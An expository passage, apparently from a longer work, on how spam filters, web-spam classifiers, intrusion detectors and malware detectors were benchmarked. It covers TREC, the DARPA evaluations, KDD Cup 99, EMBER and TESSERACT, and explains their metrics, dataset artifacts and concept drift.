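Mr. X had reported his filter's mistakes for eight months, but 421 of the roughly 9,500 messages labelled legitimate in his records were spam. To correct the labels, the organisers ran several filters over the mail, rechecked every message on which a filter disagreed with the label, and repeated this until no labels changed. Without the corrections, those 421 messages would have counted as false alarms against any filter that caught them, and the best filters' false-alarm rates would have appeared more than ten times too high.

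### The measures

The track reports call legitimate mail "ham". Their "spam misclassification" is the missed-attack rate, and their "ham misclassification" is the false-alarm rate. The main summary measure was the area above the ROC curve, a curve that plots the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail lost as the threshold moves. The area equals 1 minus the AUC from the deepfake tests:

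$$1-\text{ROCA}=P\bigl(\text{a random legitimate message scores higher than a random spam message}\bigr)$$

Suppose four legitimate messages get spam scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, and five spam messages get 0.40, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter loses one of the four legitimate messages (25%) and lets through one of the five spam messages (20%). Of the 20 possible pairs of a legitimate message and a spam message, the legitimate one scores higher in only one, 0.70 against 0.40, so the area above the ROC curve is 1/20, or 5%.

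Cormack and Lynam refused to say how many missed spam messages equal one lost letter. They compared the two errors to a car's deaths per kilometre and its fuel consumption, which nobody would add together. To get a single number from a filter's actual verdicts, they averaged the two error rates on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{lam}=\text{logit}^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(P_{\text{false}})+\text{logit}(P_{\text{missed}})}{2}\right),\qquad \text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

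In the example, the odds of the two errors are 1/3 and 1/4. Their geometric mean is 0.289, which converts back to an error rate of 22.4%. Halving the odds of either error improves the score by the same amount, so a filter can rank high even if it often makes one of the two errors. On T. M.'s mail, one IBM entry lost almost no legitimate messages but let through 66% of the spam, and it came third of 49.

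Like the equal error rate (EER), the area above the curve does not reveal a badly placed threshold. Providers also care about a small part of the curve, where false alarms are rare. Microsoft's *Notes on the CEAS*, a blog post about an anti-spam conference, says any component of a filter needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reports that the best 2005 filter missed 1.8% of the spam in the public collection when it could lose 1 legitimate message in 1,000, but 9.9% when it could lose only 1 in 10,000. The second figure is rough, because 1 in 10,000 of the collection's legitimate messages is only about four.

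### Rankings on public and private mail

In 2005 the track tested 53 filters from 17 organisations on 318,482 messages. Results on public and private mail differed no more than results on the private mailboxes differed from each other, although the organisers had expected the public collection, patched together from Enron mail, to give anomalous results.

Individual filters still moved around a good deal. These are ranks by area above the curve, out of 49 to 53 filters:

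| Filter | Public | Mr. X | S. B. | T. M. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression model, Jožef Stefan Institute | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| dbacl | 5 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| SpamGuru, IBM | 8 | 40 | 23 | 3 |
| Bogofilter | 9 | 1 | 14 | 21 |
| CRM114 | 14 | 3 | 17 | 4 |

The filter that ranked first in the public results did well everywhere, but the order of the other filters poorly predicted how they would rank on any one person's mail. A bug that made SpamGuru fail on every message over 100 KB probably explains some of the variation in its results.

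Filters ranked more consistently across mail collections in the 2006 round. Nine groups first submitted their filters for the organisers to run on newer private mail from Mr. X and S. B., and only then received one English and one Chinese public collection to run themselves. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) lists one filter from each group. The order of these filters on the English public mail has a rank correlation of 0.9 with their order on each of the two private mailboxes, where 1 would mean an identical order. The worst filter's score was nearly 60 times the best one's, and such large differences made a consistent order easier to get.

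### When the labels come late

No real user corrects every mistake at once. Cormack, in *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, therefore added a test in which labels arrived only after a delay that averaged 500 to 1,000 messages, depending on the collection. The table gives the area above the curve in percent:

| Filter | Public English, labels at once | Labels late | Mr. X, labels at once | Labels late |
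|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSBF-Lua | 0.054 | 0.167 | 0.036 | 0.065 |
| Perceptron, Tufts University | 0.060 | 0.204 | 0.069 | 0.145 |
| Compression model | 0.061 | 0.246 | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| CRM114 | 0.114 | 0.276 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Humboldt University and Strato | 0.131 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.136 |

On the public mail, the delay roughly tripled the error of the leading filters. Humboldt's entry, which its team had trained extensively beforehand, lost little and took first place. On Mr. X's mail, the delay did less harm, and two of the five filters improved slightly. A test with instant corrections favours filters that learn fast, so a buyer whose users rarely report anything might be better off with the fifth-placed system.

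Cormack (2007), in *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview*, extended the idea to four kinds of feedback. The public mail was more natural this time. According to Cormack and Lynam, in *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, it consisted of all 75,419 messages that reached one server in three months. Sculley and Wachman, in *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, report these results for three settings of their filter (D. Sculley later headed the contest platform Kaggle):

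| Labels that the filter received | Area above the curve |
|---|---|
| All 75,419, each at once | 0.009–0.010% |
| The first 10,000 only | 0.021–0.023% |
| Up to 1,000 that the filter requested | 0.014–0.048% |
| 30,388, all from one group of users | 0.086–0.092% |

The filter did worst with the 30,388 labels, three times as many as in the test that stopped after 10,000. The area above the curve stayed at 0.010–0.019% on mail to the users who had supplied the labels, but was about a hundred times as large, 1.8–1.9%, on everyone else's mail. So a filter that one person has trained may work very well for that person and badly for a colleague.

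Choosing the right messages to label made up for a shortage of labels. The filter selected messages for labeling when they scored close to the boundary between spam and legitimate mail. The best of the three settings came close to the full-feedback result with one label for every 75 messages. With 1,000 labels for randomly chosen messages, the area was about 2.9%.

By then the fully labelled test had little left to measure, because filters misclassified only about one message in a thousand. Sculley and Wachman doubted that human labellers disagreed so rarely. Their error curves jumped at message 23,337, a German stock tip in capital letters that all three versions of their filter confidently classified as spam. It was labelled legitimate, almost certainly by mistake. Sculley and Wachman also considered full feedback unrealistic for live use and saw the tests with fewer labels as steps towards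 real conditions.

### Methods that won

The 2005 winner, by Andrej Bratko and Bogdan Filipič of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, used data compression. A compression program saves space by predicting the next character from the previous ones. The filter keeps one predictive model of spam and another of legitimate mail, and assigns a new message to the class whose model predicts it better. Because the filter works on characters, spammers gain little by misspelling words.

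OSBF-Lua, the strongest filter of 2006, is a Bayesian classifier that uses past mail to estimate how strongly each feature indicates spam. Its features are pairs of nearby words, not necessarily adjacent. Assis (2007), who worked at the Brazilian telecommunications company Embratel, describes the design in *OSBF-Lua*.

By 2007, simple linear classifiers that update after each message were among the leaders. Cormack entered one himself that cuts the raw text into overlapping strings of four characters. "Viagra" gives "Viag", "iagr" and "agra", and the disguised "V1agra" still shares "agra" with it. Each string has a weight, and the message's score $s$ is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains. After the filter learns the label $y$ (1 for spam, 0 for legitimate), it changes each of those weights $w$:

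$$w\leftarrow w+\delta\left(y-\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}\right)$$

The fraction is the filter's estimate of the probability that a message is spam. A new filter's weights are all zero, so it estimates 50%. If the first message is spam and $\delta$ is 0.002, the weight of every string in it rises by $0.002\times0.5=0.001$. Messages that the filter already classifies with confidence barely change the weights.

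### Filters already in use

Many of the entrants were already products. On the 2005 public mail, counting one filter per organisation, the compression model came first, and seven open-source filters and IBM's SpamGuru took the next eight places. Most university entries ranked lower. Cormack remarked that the popular open-source filters did well, though neither as well nor as badly as earlier reports had claimed.

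Adoption is easiest to trace for OSBF-Lua. Assis had been on the CRM114 team in 2005, and *OSBF-Lua is still the best spam filter in the world* (2008) reports that his algorithm became CRM114's default classifier. The package catalogue pkgsrc.se offers OSBF-Lua as a ready-made filter and cites its contest wins. The SpamAssassin Bugzilla ticket *add OSBF/Winnow as an alternative to Bayes* proposed a related method because of its TREC scores, which shows interest but not adoption.

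A filter's speed and size probably mattered as much as its rank. Assis found that cutting the filter's database from 92 MB to 2.2 MB raised the area above the curve on the 2005 public mail only from 0.010% to 0.022%. One 2005 entry needed 22 days to sort Mr. X's 49,086 messages. Researchers had recommended support vector machines for years, but Sculley and Wachman, whose filter was based on them, knew of no large mail system that used them. They blamed the computation needed for training and a lack of proof that the method beat less demanding ones on a stream of mail. Their version limits retraining to recent messages. On the 2007 public mail, it was about as accurate with the last 500 messages in memory as with the last 5,000, and it finished in under four minutes instead of 51. On Mr. X's mail, however, the longer memory cut the error by three quarters.

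The deployed filters could also become outdated. The CRM114 team wrote in the 2007 proceedings that its widely used system had hardly changed since 2003 and that a support vector machine was two to three times as accurate.

### What a large provider can see

A company that handles mail for millions of people has evidence that no recorded mailbox contains. It can see that one address has sent the same offer to 100,000 customers within an hour, and it knows how that address has behaved before. Once a few hundred recipients report a message as spam, the company can remove it from everyone else's inbox. Cormack and Lynam excluded outside resources for privacy and repeatability, and called the value of those resources an open question.

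Pooling mail from many users also improves content filtering. Microsoft notes that filters trained on global mail perform much better than those trained on personal mail, which is consistent with how Sculley and Wachman's filter failed on other people's messages.

Google has published some of the best-known figures. In 2015 it said that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam and that under 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. The second rate could be up to five times what Microsoft's blogger thought tolerable for a single component. In 2023 Google said Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. All such figures depend on how the company decides what was spam, and Mr. X's 421 overlooked messages are a reason not to rely on user reports alone. The figures also cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the contest methods contributed.

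### Cormack's doubts

In his review *Email Spam Filtering*, Cormack (2008) wrote that much remained uncertain about how well filters worked and whether the methods of testing them were valid. One difficulty is that the definitions are circular. Spam succeeds if it evades filters, a filter succeeds if it recognises spam, and what counts as spam depends on the intentions of sender and recipient. Labellers of the Enron mail had already run into this problem when they first marked many betting-pool announcements, stock tips and religious mailings as spam, then decided that the recipients had probably signed up for them.

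Spammers also cannot adapt recorded spam to the filter being tested. After the 2006 round, Cormack concluded that spammers had not defeated content filters, since the new mail was no harder to sort than the old. During that time, spam to Mr. X had risen by about half and spam to S. B. had tripled. The comparison is decent evidence about the spam of 2006, but weaker evidence about what would happen if millions of people installed the winning filter and spammers began testing their messages against it.

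Spammers were changing their methods. In October 2006 an administrator complained on a mailing list that spam hidden in images was getting through and spoiling his Bayesian filter's training, and marlon (2006) replied that OSBF-Lua was detecting it. Microsoft's blogger later found conference talks on image spam interesting but late, because spammers had moved on. He considered one of the techniques useless in practice because its false-alarm rate was 4%. The same kind of drift affects malware detectors.

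### Live mail and commercial products

The Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS) tried to make its tests more realistic by running filters on mail as it arrived. Rawlins (2008) describes the 2007 toolkit, which copied one stream of mail to many filters and scored their classifications. KDnuggets' *CEAS 2008 Spam Filtering Challenge* (2008), the call for the next year's contest, announced tests on a live stream and private collections under the TREC procedure, with filters scored by the logistic average and the area under the ROC curve.

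OSBF-Lua, which had led on recorded mail in 2006, also won the 2008 live challenge on both measures. A live stream tests a filter against that week's new spam techniques and, if the rules allow, lets it check a sender's current reputation. But a contest filter only receives copies of the mail, so spammers never learn which filter blocked a message and have no reason to work around the winner.

The trade magazine Virus Bulletin tests complete commercial products and has continued to do so since the contests ended. Its *Anti-spam comparative review May 2009* (2009) reports that BitDefender's product for mail servers caught 84.2% of spam and blocked 1.49% of legitimate mail. These results are much worse than those of the leading TREC filters, but the TREC filters received the correct label after every message and were tested on different mail. The review also gives the false alarms as 0.096%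 of all mail. Only about 1 message in 16 was therefore legitimate, and a vendor could make the same errors look 15 times rarer by advertising the lower figure.

A product test is more directly useful to buyers than TREC was, because it covers the version on sale, with whatever reputation data the vendor supplies. Researchers learn less from it, since nobody outside the company can tell which part of the product caught the spam. In its live test, Virus Bulletin passed mail to the free programs SpamAssassin and ClamAV in batches every ten minutes, which could give them a small advantage over other products if their blacklists had been updated in the meantime.

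### Spam in search results

Web spam consists of pages that trick search engines. Some are stuffed with popular keywords, often invisible to the reader. Others belong to link farms, which are large groups of pages that link to one another to look important. The Web Spam Challenge asked teams to identify spam sites in crawls of the .uk domain that Yahoo prepared, with labels for a few thousand sites. In the 2007 round, email filters that looked only at page content did as well as methods that analysed links.

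The challenge measured how well teams identified spam, but not whether removing it improved search results. *Efficient and effective spam filtering and re-ranking for large web datasets* (Cormack, Smucker and Clarke, 2011) measured that effect on ClueWeb09, a 2009 crawl of about a billion pages. TREC had used the English half for a search contest, and teams did unexpectedly poorly, with only a quarter of their first ten results relevant on average. When one group checked a sample of its own top results from trial searches, 81% were spam or junk.

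Cormack and colleagues scored all 500 million English pages in 48 hours on an ordinary PC, using the same kind of four-character filter that Cormack had entered for email. They trained it in three ways:

- on labelled pages from the 2006 Web Spam Challenge data
- on 756 pages that they had judged by hand in under two and a half hours
- on the top ten results for each of 1,000 popular searches, such as "britney spears", which they labelled as spam without reading them, with pages from a curated web directory as the legitimate examples

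All three versions worked, and in this case accuracy carried over to a later and much larger collection. The version that used the old challenge data had an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 on the new crawl, close to the best results in the 2007 challenge, and combining all three versions raised it to 0.95.

The researchers then took the entries teams had submitted to the search contest and removed every result that was among the 70% of pages with the highest spam scores. The share of relevant pages in the first ten results rose for 36 of the 37 entries that had searched the full English collection. The exception had searched only Wikipedia, which contained little spam. A simple word-matching system rose from 8%, the worst result, to 44%, higher than any entry had scored without the filter. Even entries that already had some spam filtering improved.

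Filtering also greatly changed the ranking of the search systems. Their results before and after filtering had a correlation of 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. The original leaderboard measured, in large part, how much spam each system let in.

Some of the improvement figures are estimates, because human judges had assessed only the first 12 results of each entry and a sample of the rest. Three other estimation methods led to the same conclusion. The filter may also have removed poor pages that were not spam, but Cormack and colleagues point out that searchers would be unlikely to object. The benefit on a live search engine is harder to predict, because spammers who lost traffic would rewrite their pages, while the pages in the crawl were fixed.

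## Network intrusion and malware

Organisers of spam contests could use real mail, because most recipients know spam when they see it. Network traffic is harder to label, because an operator rarely knows what each connection was for. Publishing the traffic would also expose a site's users and its weak points. The first large contest for intrusion detectors therefore used simulated traffic from a fictional air base. Researchers who study malware (malicious software) can collect malicious files by the million, but they often have no legal right to publish the harmless programs that a detector must not flag.

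### An air base staffed by programs

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran DARPA's intrusion detection evaluations in 1998 and 1999. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines et al., 2000) describes the second round. The laboratory built an isolated network connecting a fictional base called Eyrie to a simulated internet. Programs simulated hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers who browsed the web, exchanged mail and logged in to remote machines. Sessions started at random times, at a rate that varied over the day to match a week of measurements from a real base. The simulated users mistyped their passwords about as often as real ones. Their mail contained suspicious keywords about as often as real mail did, so that the Air Force's existing detector would raise roughly its usual number of false alarms.

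The laboratory then launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types against four computers and a router. Each type scanned the network for weaknesses, knocked out a service, broke into an account, took full control of a machine or removed secret files. Many attacks were new or disguised, because detectors in the 1998 round had been bad at finding new ones.

Eight research groups received three weeks of training data, only one of which contained attacks, and then two unlabelled weeks. The data included recorded network traffic, computer logs and nightly listings of files. The groups ran 18 systems and returned lists of alerts, each with a time, the victim's address and a score. An alert counted as a detection if it gave the right victim address and its time fell during the attack or within a minute of it. The organisers excused a system for missing any type of attack its designers had not meant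 it to catch.

Nearly all the systems reached their best detection rate with 10 or fewer false alarms a day. At that false-alarm rate, the best system in each attack category detected an average of 72% of old, undisguised attacks but only 19% of new ones. Ten of the 58 attack types got past every system. Lippmann and colleagues warned that the low false-alarm figures might not hold at any real site, because the simulated traffic was light and steady and the teams had three weeks of it for tuning.

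### McHugh's critique

McHugh went much further in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), focusing mostly on the 1998 round. His main complaint was that the laboratory had never validated the background traffic. All false alarms come from that traffic, so the false-alarm rate is meaningful only if detectors react to the simulated traffic as they would to real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of harmless but odd-looking data. For example, badly written software can produce floods of packets that look just like an attack. McHugh found no sign that the simulation included any such data.

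The keyword matching that the laboratory later described addresses part of the complaint, because it gives some reason to trust the false-alarm rate of a detector that searches for those keywords. But a detector that learns the normal pattern of packets may react to different features, which nobody had checked.

The simulated base also had too little traffic. On four training days that McHugh examined, traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, compared with about 500 in one university building with about 100 workstations. For a given mix of traffic, false alarms should rise in proportion to volume, and he estimated that realistic volumes could multiply the daily number by ten to a hundred. Ten false alarms a day would then become 100 to 1,000, and the laboratory considered a detector nearly unusable if it produced more than hundreds a day.

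McHugh also objected to using false alarms per day as a measure, because changing the timestamps in the recording so that it seemed to last twice as long would halve the figure. Percentages are hard to compare because one detector makes a decision about every packet and another about every connection. DARPA set a goal of 0.1% false alarms but did not specify which unit the percentage was based on.

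The mix of attacks was unrealistic too. The 1998 data contained 114 attempts by ordinary users to take full control of a machine and only 64 scans, although scans are by far the most common hostile activity on real networks. An overall detection rate for such a mix is a poor guide to performance in the field, but DARPA's representative wanted a single number. Since most of the test attacks hit a few machines, a team could also have reduced its false alarms by ignoring the other machines on the base, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

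He accepted one result without reservation, that the detectors were very poor at finding new attacks. That conclusion hardly depends on the background traffic or the scoring, and he thought a much cheaper study could have established it. Some researchers credited the evaluation with much of their progress, while others estimated that they had spent a third to a half of their effort on evaluation work that brought them little or no benefit.

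After the 1999 round, the teams had to explain their errors, and McHugh found the explanations more useful than the scores. Many of the missed attacks were of types the teams had deliberately left out, because they had been told to concentrate on methods rather than full coverage. A company could fill those gaps before selling a product. The false alarms were more worrying, because the teams attributed them to the variety of normal traffic and its overlap with attack traffic, which are hard to fix.

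### A counter that gave the attacks away

In 2003, Mahoney and Chan found evidence that artifacts of the simulation identified the attacks in DARPA's recorded traffic. They built a trivial detector and ran it on that traffic, as Brugger (2007) recounts in *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*.

Every internet packet carries a counter called the time to live. The sender sets it, often to 128 or 255, and each router lowers it by one so that lost packets don't circulate forever. In the DARPA recordings, all the malicious packets had a counter of 126 or 253, while almost all the harmless ones had 127 or 254. The attacks therefore appear to have passed through one more router than the background traffic.

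A rule that flags counter values of 126 and 253 would therefore catch the attacks with almost no false alarms, without examining anything the attackers did. It would be worthless on a real network, where attack and normal packets both arrive from every distance. The silences in the ASVspoof recordings offered a similar shortcut. The problem is particularly bad for detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like and flag any departure from it. They would flag the unusual counter values, so their designers could easily have had good results without knowing why.

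### How KDD Cup 1999 kept the data alive

For the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, the organisers converted the network recordings from the 1998 DARPA evaluation into connection records that any general learning program could read. The records leave out the time-to-live counter, so a model cannot use that clue. But the traffic still came from the same unvalidated simulation, and nobody had shown that the remaining columns were free of similar clues.

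By 2007, according to Brugger, many security researchers said they would reject any paper that relied only on the DARPA data. Data-mining researchers kept using the contest version, and he lists five examples from the previous couple of years. They did so partly because nothing better existed. Labeling real traffic would require knowing the intention behind every connection, and anyone who could do that would not need an intrusion detector. The data-mining researchers were also often more interested in a learning method than in intrusions, and wanted to show that the method worked on a practical problem.

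The security and data-mining communities also had different reviewers, so a data-mining conference could accept a paper that a security conference would reject because of its dataset. Brugger asked data-mining reviewers to mark down or reject such papers, and asked the websites hosting the data to add a warning.

He and a colleague had run Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, on the DARPA data and concluded that the data could still show how many attacks a detector catches. The false-alarm results, however, were meaningless. This is a serious limitation because attacks are so rare that the false-alarm rate largely determines whether a detector is usable.

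### Microsoft's half-terabyte of malware

Malware contests can use data from real attacks. In 2015, Microsoft released nearly half a terabyte of data on more than 20,000 malicious Windows files (Ronen, Radu and colleagues, 2018, *Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge*). The contest ran on Kaggle, and 377 teams completed it, according to *Generative Adversarial Networks for Malware Detection* (Dunmore and colleagues, 2023).

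Participants received 10,868 labelled files and 10,873 unlabelled ones. *DAEMON* (2020) describes the format, in which each malicious program came as two text versions, one listing its raw bytes without the header and the other its machine instructions. Participants had to assign each file to one of nine families, which are groups of related malicious programs, except that one was a catch-all for any disguised malware. The score was log loss, as in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. With nine classes instead of two, spreading the probability evenly scores $\ln 9$, about 2.20, instead of 0.693.

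All of the files in the contest were malicious, so it could not measure false alarms. Sorting malware into families helps analysts who already know that a file is dangerous, but it does not show whether a system can pick out a dangerous file among the ordinary programs on an office computer.

Researchers have used the data as a detection benchmark anyway. *A Hybrid Approach For Malware Classification Using Secondary Features Fusion* (2026) adds harmless files so that a model can also learn to tell malware from harmless software. *HilEnT* (2026) does the same with a roughly equal number of harmless files from another collection. When the two classes come from different places, a model can learn to tell the collections apart instead of detecting malware. The malware is also at least 11 years old. The contest site was still accepting and scoring late entries in 2020, so anyone could keep tuning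 against the test set for years after the contest closed.

### EMBER

EMBER, which the security company Endgame released in 2018, includes harmless files, but only as lists of numerical measurements, such as each file's size, the frequency of each byte value and the contents of its header. The measurements come from static analysis, which examines a file without running it. EMBER is a benchmark with no fixed contest. Anyone can train a model on one part of the data, test it on the other and compare the result with a model that the makers supply.

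*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), the newest version of EMBER, covers 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024. Its labels come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. A file counts as malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it, and as harmless if none flags it at least 30 days after it first appeared. The dataset excludes files that meet neither condition.

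This method can label millions of files, but it limits what the benchmark can measure. If every product still misses a malicious program after a month, the benchmark labels the program harmless and counts a correct detection as a false alarm. The benchmark also leaves out unclear cases, which a deployed product has to classify.

The supplied model is trained on files from the first 52 weeks and tested on files from the following 12. It detects 94.5% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Joyce and colleagues note that many applications need a rate below 0.1%, and that many models with excellent overall scores would look much weaker by that standard.

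### Training on the future and testing with too much malware

Malware researchers usually report the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of malware caught:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Published F1 scores for Android malware detection, which are lowered by both false alarms and missed attacks, had reached 0.99. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argues that two common errors in test design had inflated them.

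One error is to train a detector on apps that are newer than some of the apps used to test it. This often happens because researchers shuffle a collection of apps and split it at random. Malware comes in families, so a random split gives the model examples of nearly every family in the test set, whereas a deployed detector has to recognize new families it has no examples of. In a subtler version of the error, the malware and the harmless apps come from different years. A model can then separate them by age, for instance because the older malware never uses recently added Android functions.

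The other error is testing with too much malware. Estimates of the malicious share of Android apps range from about 6% to 19%, and Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10%. MaMaDroid, a well-known detector, had its best published result on a test with 86% malware.

A detector's F1 score depends on the share of malware in the test set. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it catches 80 and raises 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.71. If 900 are malicious, the same detector catches 720 and raises 5 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.89.

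To measure both effects, the group tested Drebin, an older detector, and MaMaDroid on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. For a follow-up, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and added DeepDrebin, a neural network that takes the same inputs as Drebin. With correct dates, the detectors trained on 2014 and faced only later apps. These are the F1 scores:

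| Detector and apps | Mixed dates, 90% malware | Mixed dates, 10% malware | Correct dates, 90% malware | Correct dates, 10% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, 2014–2016 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid, 2014–2016 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Drebin, 2014–2018 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin, 2014–2018 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Correcting only one error can leave a misleadingly good result. On the 2014–2016 apps, both detectors still scored about 0.95 with the dates in order when 90% of the test apps were malware. But a program that labels every app malicious would also score 0.95 on that test, and would score 0.18 if 10% of the apps were malware.

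The ranking did not hold either. By the best published figures, MaMaDroid led the three detectors that Pendlebury and colleagues compared, and it came last once they had corrected the errors. To rank detectors that lose accuracy at different speeds, they averaged the monthly scores over the test period:

$$\text{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{F_1(k)+F_1(k+1)}{2}$$

$F_1(k)$ is the score in month $k$ of $N$ months. Over two years, DeepDrebin led with 0.64, ahead of Drebin with 0.58 and MaMaDroid with 0.32, which suggested that neural networks age better. When Kan and colleagues extended the test to four years, that advantage disappeared, with 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin. (DeepDrebin's 0.36 in the table is hard to square with that average, so its exact level is uncertain.)

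Changing the training data helps only a little. Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data from 10% to 55%. Over the first two years of testing, missed attacks fell from 3,716 to 2,113, but false alarms rose from 596 to 2,970, and average F1 rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

### Twelve years of Android apps

Drift is change over time in attacks or in normal data that makes a trained system less accurate. The longest public measurement of it for Android comes from Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, who assembled about a million apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained four common kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. These are the results for the best one:

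| Test apps | F1 | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014, held back from training | 97.5% | under 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The share of attacks the detector missed rose to nearly two thirds, while false alarms fell by half. A company running it would have seen fewer complaints every year and could easily have believed the detector was improving. Haque and colleagues think the false-alarm rate stayed low because harmless apps change less than malicious ones.

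The decline was uneven, with scores dropping sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovering somewhat, and dropping sharply again between 2023 and 2024. The F1 scores also partly reflect the supply of malware, which was scarce in 2017 and in the last three years, but this does not affect the rate of missed attacks. How fast a detector decays evidently depends a good deal on the data. On an older collection covering 2012 to 2018, the same type of model fell from 86% to 67% in its second test year and then stayed at about 68%.

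No vendor would leave a detector unchanged for a decade, so these figures describe the loss that retraining has to prevent. The loss is much smaller over shorter periods. In the four-year test by Kan and colleagues, Drebin averaged 0.75 in the first three months, 0.62 by the end of the first year and 0.14 in the last three months. The EMBER2024 model showed little sign of decay on files up to 12 weeks newer than its training data. Retraining every few months would probably prevent most of the loss.

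Reliable malware labels are hard to get in time for retraining. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier work in which antivirus verdicts took about a year to settle, and Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days before collecting theirs. A company that retrains every month has to use either recent files with doubtful labels or older files with reliable ones. The spam filters that received corrections late had much the same problem.

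### Files that every product missed at first

EMBER2024 also contains a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first. At least five unrelated products flagged each file when VirusTotal scanned it again a month or more later. Joyce and colleagues tested models on a mix of these files and the harmless files from the ordinary test set.

They summarise the results with the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how many of the alarms are real as the detector catches more and more of the malware. A perfect detector scores 1. They ran a similar test with 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from the training data:

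| Malicious files in the test | Malware as share of test | Precision-recall area | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| From new families | 0.9% | 0.899 | |
| Missed by all products at first | 2.0% | 0.572 | 0.954 |

The fall from 0.997 to 0.572 exaggerates the difference, because the area under the precision-recall curve depends on the base rate. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.50 when half the files are malicious and 0.02 when 2% are. But the low base rate does not explain the whole fall, since new families were even rarer in their test and the model did much better on them. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the base rate, also got worse. The chance that the model rates a random harmless file as more suspicious than a random malicious one rose from 0.3% to 4.6%.

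The size of the drop varied by file type. A model trained only on Android apps had an area under the ROC curve of 0.987 on ordinary malware and 0.910 on the files the products had missed. The same measure fell from 0.991 to 0.907 for PDF documents, but only from 0.998 to 0.987 for programs built with Microsoft's .NET framework.

The EMBER2024 model had difficulty detecting files that had first got past commercial products, even though the files were not chosen for their ability to fool it. The model was trained on those products' later verdicts. Different static detectors apparently tend to fail on the same files, so adding a second one brings less protection than its accuracy on ordinary malware would suggest.

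### Contests for attackers

Evasion contests test a detector against opponents who work to defeat that particular detector, which is a harder test than malware that evades it by luck or because it is new. Participants receive malicious files and access to one or more detectors, and they score when an altered file gets through and still does what the original did. Joyce and colleagues count such contests among the uses of EMBER, and Microsoft ran one in 2021. The success rate in these contests measures how often detectors miss malware that contestants have deliberately altered to evade them. It cannot predict how much malware gets through on an ordinary day, because contestants concentrate on a few files and most criminals have no need to.

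The Android malware competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, tests defenders. Teams enter detectors, and the organisers measure how well they perform on deliberately altered apps and, separately, on apps newer than the training data. Separating the two is sensible because they need different remedies. Retraining on recent malware restores much of the accuracy lost on newer apps, but an attacker who can test files against the retrained detector may simply alter their apps again to evade it.

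### What reached the products

Machine learning is now a normal part of antivirus software. Joyce and colleagues, who include employees of CrowdStrike and Cisco, describe the products on VirusTotal as using a mixture of signatures, hand-written rules of thumb and machine learning. A signature is a pattern that identifies a known threat. The other two methods are meant to catch new malware and variants that no longer match a signature.

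The contribution of the public benchmarks is harder to judge. Security companies collect malware from their customers' computers and exchange it with each other, while most academics have no access to such data, so much of the help has gone from companies to researchers. Microsoft's files and EMBER are examples, as is the *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset* (2022), for which the antivirus company Avast contributed records of how 48,976 malicious programs behaved when they ran. More than 600 publications have cited the first EMBER dataset. In a sample of them, 82% of the authors' affiliations were academic and 18% were in industry, so companies at least take part in the research.

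Vendors can reasonably respond to the poor results in this section by pointing out that a static classifier is only one layer among several. If it misses a file, a signature may still match, or another part of the product may stop the program once it misbehaves. Vendors can also update their products within hours, whereas researchers deliberately freeze benchmark models. The EMBER2024 challenge set partly supports this defence, since several products later caught each file in it. Joyce and colleagues also describe such complete misses as rare.

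The later detection did not help anyone who had already opened the file. Layers of defense protect a customer only to the extent that they miss different files, and the static detectors in these tests often missed the same ones. VirusTotal results cannot show whether an installed product would catch a file, because VirusTotal's scanners do not do everything that the product does. A file that passes every scanner might still set off an alarm when it runs on a customer's computer.

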